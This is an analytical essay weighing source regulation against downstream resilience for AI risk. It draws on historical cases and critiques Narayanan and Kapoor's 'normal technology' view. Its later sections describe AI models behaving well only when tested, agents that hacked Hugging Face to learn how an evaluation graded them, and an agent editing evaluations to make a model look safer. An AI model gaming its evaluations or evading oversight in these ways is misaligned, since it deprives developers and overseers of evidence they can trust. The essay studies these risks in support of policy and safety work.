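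The treaty froze CFC use at 1986 levels and scheduled cuts of 50% by the end of the century. It gave poorer countries ten extra years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Much of the argument in Washington was over whether later cuts should require a majority vote after a scientific review or go ahead automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop them. Ronald Reagan chose automatic cuts, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Domestic Policy Council to President Reagan* records, and the treaty adopted that rule for its final 30% cut. The treaty kept the scientific reviews, so governments could adjust the cuts if they proved too large or too small. Governments soon found that they were too small, and in 1990 and 1992 agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

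A firm schedule also gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a briefing by the chief American negotiator, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this argument within the administration. Papers attached to the briefing suggest that industry could make the first 20% cut with existing products but would need new ones for the next 30%.

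Several things made CFCs unusually easy to control. According to the same papers, the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90% of world production and use. The main American industry group had also dropped its total opposition to limits in 1986. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* notes that Benedick later gave part of the credit to cheap substitutes, which arrived just as the treaty took effect. It's therefore hard to tell how well the treaty would have worked if substitutes had been expensive. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

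The treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole.

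Ozone is recovering more slowly and less evenly. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). That made it one of the five weakest holes since 1992. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, because weather strongly affects the hole. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reports that weather caused a greater loss in 2026. The long-term recovery remains on course. The UN-backed assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. On that projection, even this very successful treaty will take almost 80 years to undo the damage over the Antarctic.

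Prevention also led to another problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

### Hats and sunglasses

A famous story from the treaty talks involves a proposal to rely on downstream defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, published at the end of May 1987, reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had made the proposal in a closed meeting of Reagan's Domestic Policy Council. He suggested that the administration consider urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream, as one possible alternative to limiting CFCs. Environmental groups called it the "Ray-Ban Plan" and demanded Hodel's resignation. One campaigner pointed out that crops and fish wouldn't wear hats. Time's *Environment*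 reported more bluntly that Hodel had recommended hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty.

Hodel denied the story. "I did not argue that sunglasses and hats and lotions were the solutions," he told the conservative weekly Human Events, in a 20 June article in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone (4 of 9)* (2024). He said the council had discussed sun protection as a separate health issue, because skin cancer had already increased for reasons unrelated to CFCs. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* calls the evidence for the story weak and notes that his denials were consistent.

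Hodel's spokesman had been less firm at first. He told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't know exactly how Hodel had put it, and that an awareness campaign should be one of several options for the president. This fits a milder version of the story, in which Hodel mentioned sun protection as an option but didn't propose it as a full replacement for the treaty.

Hodel's department's position on the treaty is better documented. In the June memorandum to Reagan, the Interior Department supported freezing CFC use. It wanted the 20% cut only if a majority of countries voted for it after a review in 1990, and it opposed scheduling anything further. Benedick, who was not a neutral witness, wrote that the department was also raising extra demands to prevent an agreement. Hodel resisted a strong treaty, but nobody has shown that he wanted people to rely on hats instead.

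White House economists considered what relying on sun protection would mean. Their notes are in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (2025). They estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. This would cost at most $13 billion, roughly a hundredth of the benefit. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, but at a much less favourable ratio of benefit to cost.

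These figures assumed that nobody would change their behaviour to avoid the sun. This exaggerates the number of deaths, but the economists didn't think it undermined their case. Avoiding the sun "could be very costly" too, they wrote, because people value being able to go outside freely. Their point applies to downstream defences in general, whose burden includes everything people give up, year after year, to stay safe. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits the analysis with helping to win over undecided officials. It also cites a later EPA estimate that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

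### Steamboats, meatpacking and mining

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary regulation to deal with AI companies that cut corners on safety. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says such races to the bottom are common in history, and its examples include American steamboats, meatpacking and mining. Companies saved money on safety while passengers, customers and workers were harmed, until regulation made the companies pay for the harm. People in each industry did learn from disasters, but the remedy was a rule for the producer.

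Steamboat boilers exploded often in the early nineteenth century. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (Burke 1966) cites an official estimate of 233 explosions and more than 2,500 deaths by 1848. Congress passed a first law in 1838, but it set no technical standards, boat owners paid the inspectors, and the explosions continued. A second law in 1852 limited boiler pressure, made inspectors test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure, and required engineers and pilots to hold licences. It also required ironworks to stamp their names on boiler plates. Passenger boats had to carry lifeboats and life preservers too, but these downstream defences did little to protect people near an exploding boiler. The law reduced the danger but did not end it. In 1865 the steamboat Sultana, which had a badly patched boiler and far too many passengers, exploded on the Mississippi,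 and more than 1,100 people died.

In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants. Government investigators confirmed much of it, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act within months. The act required federal inspectors to examine animals before and after slaughter, and companies could not sell meat across state lines without the inspectors' approval. Customers could have protected themselves a little by cooking meat thoroughly, but they couldn't tell what was in processed meat such as sausage.

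The law did much less for the workers, who were Sinclair's main concern. Narayanan and Kapoor mention worker safety in meatpacking alongside food safety, but general federal standards for workplaces came only in 1970. The inspectors looked for diseased or spoiled meat but could not see bacteria. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from one restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. The government then required testing for dangerous bacteria and made companies identify the points in their plants where contamination could occur.

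Coal mining took the longest to control. In 1907 accidents killed 3,242 American coal miners, about one in every 210. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 for research and rescue, but its staff had no general right to inspect mines until 1941. Strict federal regulation came in 1969, after an explosion in West Virginia killed 78 men. It required four inspections of every underground mine each year, imposed fines and limited coal dust. By 1970 there were far fewer miners, and deaths had already fallen to 260, or about one in 560. State laws and better equipment must therefore explain much of the early improvement. In 2020 accidents killed five coal miners.

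Coal dust is a better comparison for gradual AI risk than an explosion because it damages the lungs over decades. Black lung disease declined for about 30 years after a 1969 law limited dust in mines, then came back. Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Continued Increase in Prevalence of Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis in the United States*, found signs of the disease in more than 10% of miners who had worked at least 25 years, and in about one in five of those in central Appalachia. The dust limit was in force the whole time, which suggests that a rule at the source can also fail slowly if nobody checks whether it still works.

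In all three industries, Congress acted only after many people had died, and it improved weak laws after further disasters. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that societies can learn from failure. But it doesn't support relying on downstream defence, because the effective laws required boat owners, packing companies and mine operators to act before anyone got hurt.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still oppose strict rules for AI developers. They want regulators to focus on how organisations use AI, with some exceptions such as transparency requirements, and they could compare a hospital that deploys a model to a steamboat owner. These cases don't show whether to regulate the developer or the organisation that uses the model. A mining company both creates the danger and runs the mine, whereas one company often builds an AI model that thousands of others use. The 1852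 law covered both boat owners and ironworks, probably because an owner can't easily tell whether a boiler plate is sound.

### Levees and wildfires

Preventing harm can also make the next disaster worse. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, prevents almost all small floods, so people build on land that looks safe. A flood large enough to overtop or break the levee then reaches many more homes than it would have before the levee was built. Levees are a downstream defence, like the coastal embankments of Bangladesh, rather than control at the source, because they don't control the rain that causes the flood.

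Nicholas Pinter's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back on U.S. Floodplains* (2005) looks at the St Louis area after the Mississippi flood of 1993. Within 12 years, developers had built about 28,000 homes and nearly 27 square kilometres of commercial and industrial buildings on land that had been under water. Much of that land lay behind new or enlarged levees. The whole region might have been growing, so these figures don't show how much people would have built without the levees.

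Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. Across the United States, urban growth on flood plains sped up by 62% after levees were built, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. Towns may have built levees where they already expected to grow, so the levees may not have caused the whole difference. Ding and colleagues also found that the effect weakened over time, and linked this to flood policies introduced since the 1970s. Levees seem to do less harm when a government also restricts what people build behind them.

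Fire suppression has a similar flaw. In 1910 huge fires in the northern Rocky Mountains killed about 85 people, and the US Forest Service decided to put out every fire quickly. From 1935 its official goal was to control each one by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. But light fires had burned through many western forests every decade or two, clearing away small trees and dead wood, and without those fires the fuel built up.

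*Operational resilience in western US frequent-fire forests* (North, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys of dry forests in California's Sierra Nevada from 1911 and 2011. The number of trees per hectare had risen six- to sevenfold, while the average tree was half the size. Fire suppression was only part of the cause, because loggers had also removed many large trees. Crowded small trees carry flames up into the canopy, where firefighters can do little.

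Putting out fires also makes the remaining fires more severe on average, even if no fuel builds up. Crews can stop most fires in mild weather, so the ones that escape tend to burn on the hottest, driest and windiest days. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*, Kreider and colleagues (2024) simulated this effect and found that, over a human lifetime, it was larger than that of either fuel accumulation or climate change alone. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because the result comes from a model.

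The Forest Service learned the wrong lesson from a disaster, and the mistake took several decades to become obvious. Levees and fire crews held back floods and fires while the number of houses or the amount of fuel at risk kept growing. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because it removed the cause of the damage. A safety measure for AI could create the same problem if it removed the small, frequent failures that keep people alert but left the underlying fault in place.

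### Five conditions

These histories suggest five conditions under which resilience can carry most of the burden:

- Society survives each failure, so people can learn from it and rebuild.
- People see the harm soon and can tell what caused it.
- Defences spread faster than the hazard grows.
- The hazard does not act on the defenders, for example by disabling their equipment or misleading them.
- The source is hard to control, so prevention would achieve little or cost too much.

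The first four conditions affect how well downstream defences work, and the last affects whether there is a better alternative. In the table, "yes" always means the condition favours resilience.

| Hazard | Society survives each failure | Harm seen and attributed soon | Defences spread faster than hazard grows | Hazard does not act on defenders | Source hard to control | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
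| Cyclones in Bangladesh | Yes | Yes | Yes, after decades | Yes | Yes | Downstream |
| US road traffic | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Both |
| Internet worms | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Downstream |
| Social media feeds | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Little so far |
| Medicines | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Source |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Doubtful | No | No | Yes | No | Source |
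| Steamboats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mostly source |
| Meatpacking | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Source |
| Coal mining | Yes | Explosions yes, lung disease no | No | Yes | No | Mostly source |
| River floods | Yes | Yes | Not where levees drew building | Yes | Yes | Downstream |
| Wildfires in the western US | Yes | Fires yes, fuel build-up no | No | Yes | Mostly | Downstream |

The conditions are inferred from 11 well-known cases, most of them American. The table's entries are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several of them. The table illustrates the conditions with the same 11 cases, so a good fit is not an independent test. A selection that included nuclear materials and encryption, where governments tried to limit who could obtain a technology, could show a different pattern.

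Given those limits, the clearest pattern is that governments usually regulated a hazard at its source when they could. They could reach the producer in seven of the cases, and in six they ended up regulating it heavily. The exception is social media, even though only a few companies run the main feeds. In the four cases where governments couldn't reach the source, people relied on downstream defences. What governments did in these cases wasn't always what they should have done.

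Where people did rely on downstream defences, the results were generally better when the other conditions were met. Bangladesh meets them all and has the most impressive record. Flood and wildfire defences fell behind as houses and fuel accumulated, and both have done worse.

Road and steamboat accidents and mine explosions were visible, and society survived them all. These conditions should have suited resilience, yet rules for producers still saved many lives. Such conditions make resilience workable but not necessarily the better choice, so a cheap control at the source may still be worth using.

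The column on defenders contains almost no variation, so these cases can't show how much that condition matters. Boilers, storms and chlorine atoms don't respond to what people do about them. Malicious software and social media feeds are partial, mild exceptions. People who write worms can adapt them to new defences, and some malicious programs switch off antivirus software. Social media feeds carry much of the public debate about whether to regulate them. None of the 11 hazards could recognise an inspection and behave differently during it.

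## The argument that downstream defences are enough for AI

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can manage AI mainly with defences outside the AI model, much as they managed computer worms. They accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable, but say people would lose control only if a capable system also gained power, meaning the ability to change its environment. For example, a model that could run an electricity grid has no power over the grid until somebody connects it.

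People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure it would not use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and instead want to limit how much power any AI system gets. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they add that many of these limits lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a rule that two employees must approve every large bank transfer still applies when the software requesting the transfer gets better.

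They describe what they regard as the median outcome and leave out military AI. Their forecast could therefore be correct and still leave open how likely a catastrophe is, which many supporters of prevention worry about.

### Why safeguards inside a model are brittle

The argument starts with misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who wants to break into a large company. The attacker searches social media for employees who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and uses the passwords they give away to get into their accounts.

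A marketing firm might also ask a model for a persuasive, personal email. The attack is harmful because of how the attacker combines the steps, and that combination exists only in the attacker's own code. A model strict enough to refuse the attacker will also refuse the marketing firm. The developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data, but this would break the basic security rule that every program should have access only to what it needs, and would give thieves a new way to get at the data.

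Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong at the target of an attack. Companies can filter email and train staff, browsers can block malicious websites, and operating systems can prevent unauthorised access. These measures work much the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would put the defences where someone has to buy materials or order DNA.

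They also think restricting models can hurt defenders. Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. A model that refused all such work would be useless for this, while determined attackers could still train their own.

The phishing example suits their argument unusually well, because every request in it is ordinary. A request for detailed help in making a virus more contagious is suspicious by itself, and very few people have a good reason to make it, so refusing it turns away far fewer legitimate users. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also look at many requests together and notice that one customer has ordered 500 emails to employees of the same bank, though an attacker could avoid this by spreading the work over several accounts or using an open-weight model. The argument therefore shows that safeguards inside a model can't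 be the only defence against misuse, but not that they are weak for every kind of request.

### Extending the argument to misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say the primary defence against misalignment is also downstream. A hospital or power company that has secured its systems against human hackers also has some protection against a misaligned AI that tries to break in. They add that AI systems have to earn trust, and that AI helps people detect deception.

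Narayanan and Kapoor use the point about trust to answer a well-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give important decisions to a system before it had proved reliable in less important ones. A system that took commands so literally would fail early, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

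The self-driving car industry gives this argument some support. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a more aggressive rival, which then fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo's safety record helped cause its success. But they compare only four companies, and a car crash on a public street is very easy to notice.

A system's good record in a minor role is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a major one if it can tell when the stakes are low. A clerk who plans to embezzle can handle the petty cash honestly for years. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a survey of current safeguards, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The safety report also found that current systems aren't capable of causing a severe loss of control, so the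 problem mostly concerns later systems.

Records also go out of date when developers replace their models. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe a system they built to value companies in the style of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Its valuations of the same company vary between runs, and only about two-thirds fall within roughly 7% of the average. They also found that a new OpenAI model gave more pessimistic assessments of financial markets than the previous one, apparently as a side effect of an attempt to make it less flattering. An organisation that gives an AI system more responsibility because of its record may be relying on evidence about a model that the supplier has since changed.

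Dhar and Sedoc reach a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Because the technology offers no firm guarantees, they want regulators to control how people use it, for instance by setting how much variation is acceptable in each application. This works well for random error, which a user can measure by running the system many times, but repeated runs are much less useful against a system that behaves well whenever someone is measuring it.

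Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have already shown a degree of deception. They call it an engineering problem and note that defenders have advantages, since they can use AI to look for deception and examine the inside of a model. They add that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. This is a reasonable reply, but developers must do much of the work it calls for, and downstream defences such as a hospital's email filter can't make up for it if they don't.

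### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", by which they mean that people don't know whether the risk is zero but could find out through more observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't. The 2% came from imprecise measurements of its path, and further observations settled the question.

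They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more measurement won't remove much of it. They think misalignment is more like the asteroid, because research could show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for real systems.

A risk can be "speculative" in this sense and still be likely. Someone who was 90% sure that advanced AI would be dangerously misaligned, but expected research to settle the question, would be describing a speculative risk. That a risk is speculative is a reason to do research, and sometimes a reason to wait for the results before paying for prevention.

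A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real and *C* the cost of preventing it. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth, but that if the danger is real, the delay causes an extra loss *D*. Acting now costs *C* either way. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real and *C* + *D* if it is, so its expected cost is *p*(*C* + *D*). Waiting is therefore cheaper when

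*pD* < (1 − *p*)*C*

At the asteroid's 2% chance of impact, waiting has a lower expected cost than acting immediately as long as the delay would add a loss of less than 49 times the cost of prevention. For YR4, the delay added almost no loss, because astronomers needed only a little more time and the possible impact in 2032 was years away.

Unlike the asteroid, AI has no known deadline. Developers also keep building more capable systems while researchers gather evidence, whereas an asteroid stays the same while astronomers study it. AI systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. If the harm would be permanent, *D* could be enormous, and even a small *p* would then justify spending on prevention now.

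Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p*. They argue that AI risk has no useful set of similar past events and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. That is an equally good reason to distrust any exact budget for prevention and any claim that the risk is small enough to set aside.

They also argue, without relying on probability, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument weighs against measures such as a compulsory licence for building models, but much less against prevention that restricts nobody, such as public funding for alignment research or a company's decision to test its own model more thoroughly. Uncertainty about whether the risk is zero therefore supports starting with cheap, reversible prevention,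 but doesn't justify neglecting prevention altogether.

### Four groups of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" policies because they expect these to help however AI develops.

| Group | Examples | If AI proves much harder to control than they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Broad resilience of society | Protect the free press, democracy and fair labour markets | Still helps |
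| Foundations for defence and policy | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts into government | Still helps |
| Defences that help in any future | Build early warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers, encourage defenders to adopt AI | Still helps |
| Measures suited to AI as a normal technology | Promote competition and open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, divide oversight among several regulators | Could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

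They acknowledge a problem with the fourth group. Supporting open-source AI would help govern a normal technology, they write, but would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They see no compromise that avoids this tension, because the alternative, nonproliferation, would concentrate power. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

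A government could reverse some measures in that group much more easily than others. It could merge several regulators into one within a few years, or stop subsidising AI for defenders, but it could not recall an open-weight model. Being ready to change course is therefore least useful for open releases, where a mistake could matter most. A more cautious version of their plan would adopt the rest of the fourth group and decide on each open release separately, according to what the model can do.

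The first three groups don't depend on AI being a normal technology. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It accepts that the policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down would be especially risky for people defending the targets of an abnormal technology. Some of the policies, such as transparency requirements, also act on developers, so even this programme is not purely downstream.

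### Adaptation as a complement

Bernardi and colleagues make a more modest case for downstream defences. They want adaptation to complement measures at the source, not replace them, and they don't claim that the main defence against every danger lies downstream. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect source measures to become less practical as training gets cheaper, and they point out that people can steal models or remove their safeguards.

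Their division of adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy fits phishing easily. It is harder to apply to their example of society losing control to AI decision-makers, which is more relevant to gradual AI risk.

Nobody in this example intends any harm. AI systems seem cheaper or better than people at making decisions, so companies, governments and armies rely on them more and more. The systems may produce work and records that people can't check unaided, so organisations use AI auditors too. The initial harm comes when AI systems make important decisions at scale without effective human oversight. Some of these decisions may be much worse than a person's would have been, even if the average decision is better. In the worst case, the systems are misaligned and people can't regain control.

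To avoid this, a government could keep AI out of certain important roles until developers had shown it was trustworthy, much as governments require trials for new medicines. As a defence, the government could protect whistleblowers, audit some decisions before anyone acts on them and require human approval for others. A 2023 American bill, for example, would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons autonomously. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role, the way competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers. Organisations could also share reports of failures so that others could spot a pattern.

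Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that they would work. Human approval is the most doubtful of them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every decision, the person tends to become a rubber stamp, or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. This would be much less of a problem for a rule limited to nuclear launches, where decisions are very rare, than for a welfare office that makes thousands of decisions a day.

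The list of defences includes investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish even where people can't supervise them. This is alignment research, which addresses the risk at its source. Its inclusion suggests that purely downstream defences are hard to find once people can no longer check what AI systems do.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe what a society needs in order to keep adapting. It has to repeat a cycle of three steps:

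1. Identify and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H gave an early example by funding work to secure infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. When the risk is loss of control to AI decision-makers, the cycle's first step would mean tracking which decisions organisations have handed over and whether staff can still make them.

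The cycle can fail at any step. The first step is difficult because AI's part in a harm is often indirect. People can also know the danger and the remedy and still not act, as happened for decades with smoking. Bernardi and colleagues are especially concerned about damage that becomes permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Their example is mass unemployment that leads to political instability, which would be harder to fix than the early job losses. Even a country that is quite good at adapting could respond too slowly to this kind of harm.

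### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, revised parts of their position in September after incidents such as one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and evaluating a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underrated how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how quickly it could advance in a single field such as cybersecurity.

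The misjudgement about development and evaluation weakens the original argument most. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had summarised their thesis as the claim that risks materialise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". They had also relied on organisations testing a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. The OpenAI agents were still being evaluated, so the harm came from the test itself. A hospital or bank can decide when to start using a model, but not what a developer's agents can reach during a test.

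In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that in cybersecurity, advances in automated bug-finding tend to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the offence-defence balance, and they consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think most of their framework has held up. They say the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, which is that warning signs appear while AI systems are still far from causing serious harm. They continue to reject the assumption that any rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They want governments to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

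They favour spending additional money on controlling AI agents over aligning them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves. These standards would apply to developers, often before release. The revised view therefore relies more on measures at the source than the 2025 essay did, but still gives alignment a smaller role than supporters of prevention would.

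### Defences against a system with legitimate access

The weakest step in the 2025 argument is the move from misuse to misalignment. The phishing example shows that a model can't reliably stop misuse, because the evidence of the attacker's bad intent lies outside the model. Misalignment involves no attacker. The fault lies in the system's design or its instructions, where developers can at least look for it. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about phishing and still think that work on the model is the best way to prevent misalignment.

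The claim that the same defences work against both human attackers and AI systems is partly right. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether a terrorist or an AI system placed the order. Once a power company patches a software flaw, neither a human hacker nor an AI agent can use that flaw to break in. These defences operate at the boundary between one organisation and another, and they work the same way whether a human or an AI system is on the other side.

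Many downstream defences do nothing about an AI system that already has access. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers has a valid login, a normal reason to read invoices and permission to send money. If it starts paying the wrong accounts, the email filter and the firewall have nothing to detect.

Companies have protections against dishonest employees, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention financial controls as one layer of defence against misalignment. A payment limit would reduce the damage, and an auditor might notice the missing money. But these controls work partly because a dishonest employee can handle only so many payments a day, risks going to prison and usually needs an accomplice to get past a second check. An AI agent can make thousands of payments in an hour, and the threat of prison may influence the company's directors but can't be relied on to deter the agent.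 If the company uses the same model to approve the payments, one flaw could lead to both a bad payment and its approval, which would be a common-cause failure.

The problem is greatest inside AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a developer that uses AI agents for its own coding and research. It defines loss of control in this setting as the developer being unable to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Those changes can affect the company's code, infrastructure and the evaluations it uses to test models.

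An agent with permission to edit an evaluation could introduce a fault that makes the next model look safer than it is. Customers could still limit what that model does on their own systems, but the misleading evidence they received would give them less reason to think they needed to. Only the developer can keep its agents away from the evaluations or have someone independent check every change the agents make.

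## The argument that misaligned AI must be prevented at the source

Supporters of prevention think downstream defences will fail against misaligned AI in general, and not only inside the companies that build it. People often associate this view with a machine that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than its makers and seizes power. But the argument also works without a sudden leap or a single all-powerful system. In that form it has five premises:

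1. Companies, governments and armies hand over more and more of their work to AI systems.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned in ways that look like success to the people checking them.
3. As the handover continues, people become less able to notice the fault and take the work back.
4. At some point they can't take it back at all, although no single step was irreversible.
5. Before that point, work on the AI systems themselves prevents more of the harm than defences elsewhere.

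History supports premise 1 well, since organisations have long handed work to cheaper machines. It gives some support to premise 2, because schools, police forces and companies often hit their targets while failing at their real purpose. It can't settle premises 3 and 4. Every institution so far has needed people to run it, so nobody knows how one would behave without them. Humanity has also never lost control of its future for good, but that is weak evidence about a kind of danger it has never faced. Premise 5 depends on the engineering and cost of AI safety measures, so history can't settle it either.

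### Errors that nobody can learn from

Resilience relies on society surviving each failure and learning from it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers dangers that don't allow this. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The usual approach to danger is to watch what happens, limit the damage and improve precautions. Bostrom argues that this fails "when there is no opportunity to learn from failure". People would have to foresee the danger and get their precautions right the first time.

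Besides extinction, his definition includes futures in which humanity survives with very advanced technology but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" condition. A slow and permanent loss of control to AI systems could therefore qualify even if nobody died.

Bostrom also warns against trusting an analysis that finds a danger to be tiny, because the analysis may be wrong. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose too that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1%. The overall chance is

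0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. The weakness of this method is that someone has to guess how likely the catastrophe is if the experts are wrong, and for AI that guess is as hard to justify as any other probability.

Bostrom admits that acting early has its own dangers. Few institutions can respond sensibly to a hypothetical threat, and leaders could use such a threat to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thinks a badly run attempt at prevention could increase the total risk.

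His argument applies most directly to a single fatal error. In a gradual process no single step has to be fatal, so supporters of prevention need to explain why people wouldn't learn in time. Let *w* be the year in which people recognise the harm, *r* the number of years they need to reverse it, and *T* the year after which they no longer can. Trial and error works only if

*w* + *r* < *T*

In a sudden catastrophe, people recognise the harm at about the moment it becomes permanent, so no response is fast enough. A gradual process may leave decades for a response, but it becomes dangerous if people recognise the harm late, or if reversal takes longer the more work people have handed to AI. For example, a tax office might need eight years to train people to replace its AI systems, and its last experienced trainers might retire in 2040. Its managers would then have to recognise the problem by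 2032 to finish the training in time.

The best answer is staged adoption, in which AI systems have to prove reliable in minor roles first. Failures then happen early, while people can still do the work themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that organisations are cautious when mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

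*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, quotes this evidence but argues that it covers only the most cautious users and that the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't measure how much control people have handed over, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. But much of this use began without any formal decision by a hospital or law firm, so an organisation can come to depend on AI without going through any stages.

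Staged adoption still keeps misaligned systems that fail openly out of important roles, but it doesn't stop those that behave well only during trials. Even when systems are aligned, each trial tests only one system in one organisation, and nobody tests what happens once every bank, hospital and ministry has made the same change.

### Good scores and bad outcomes

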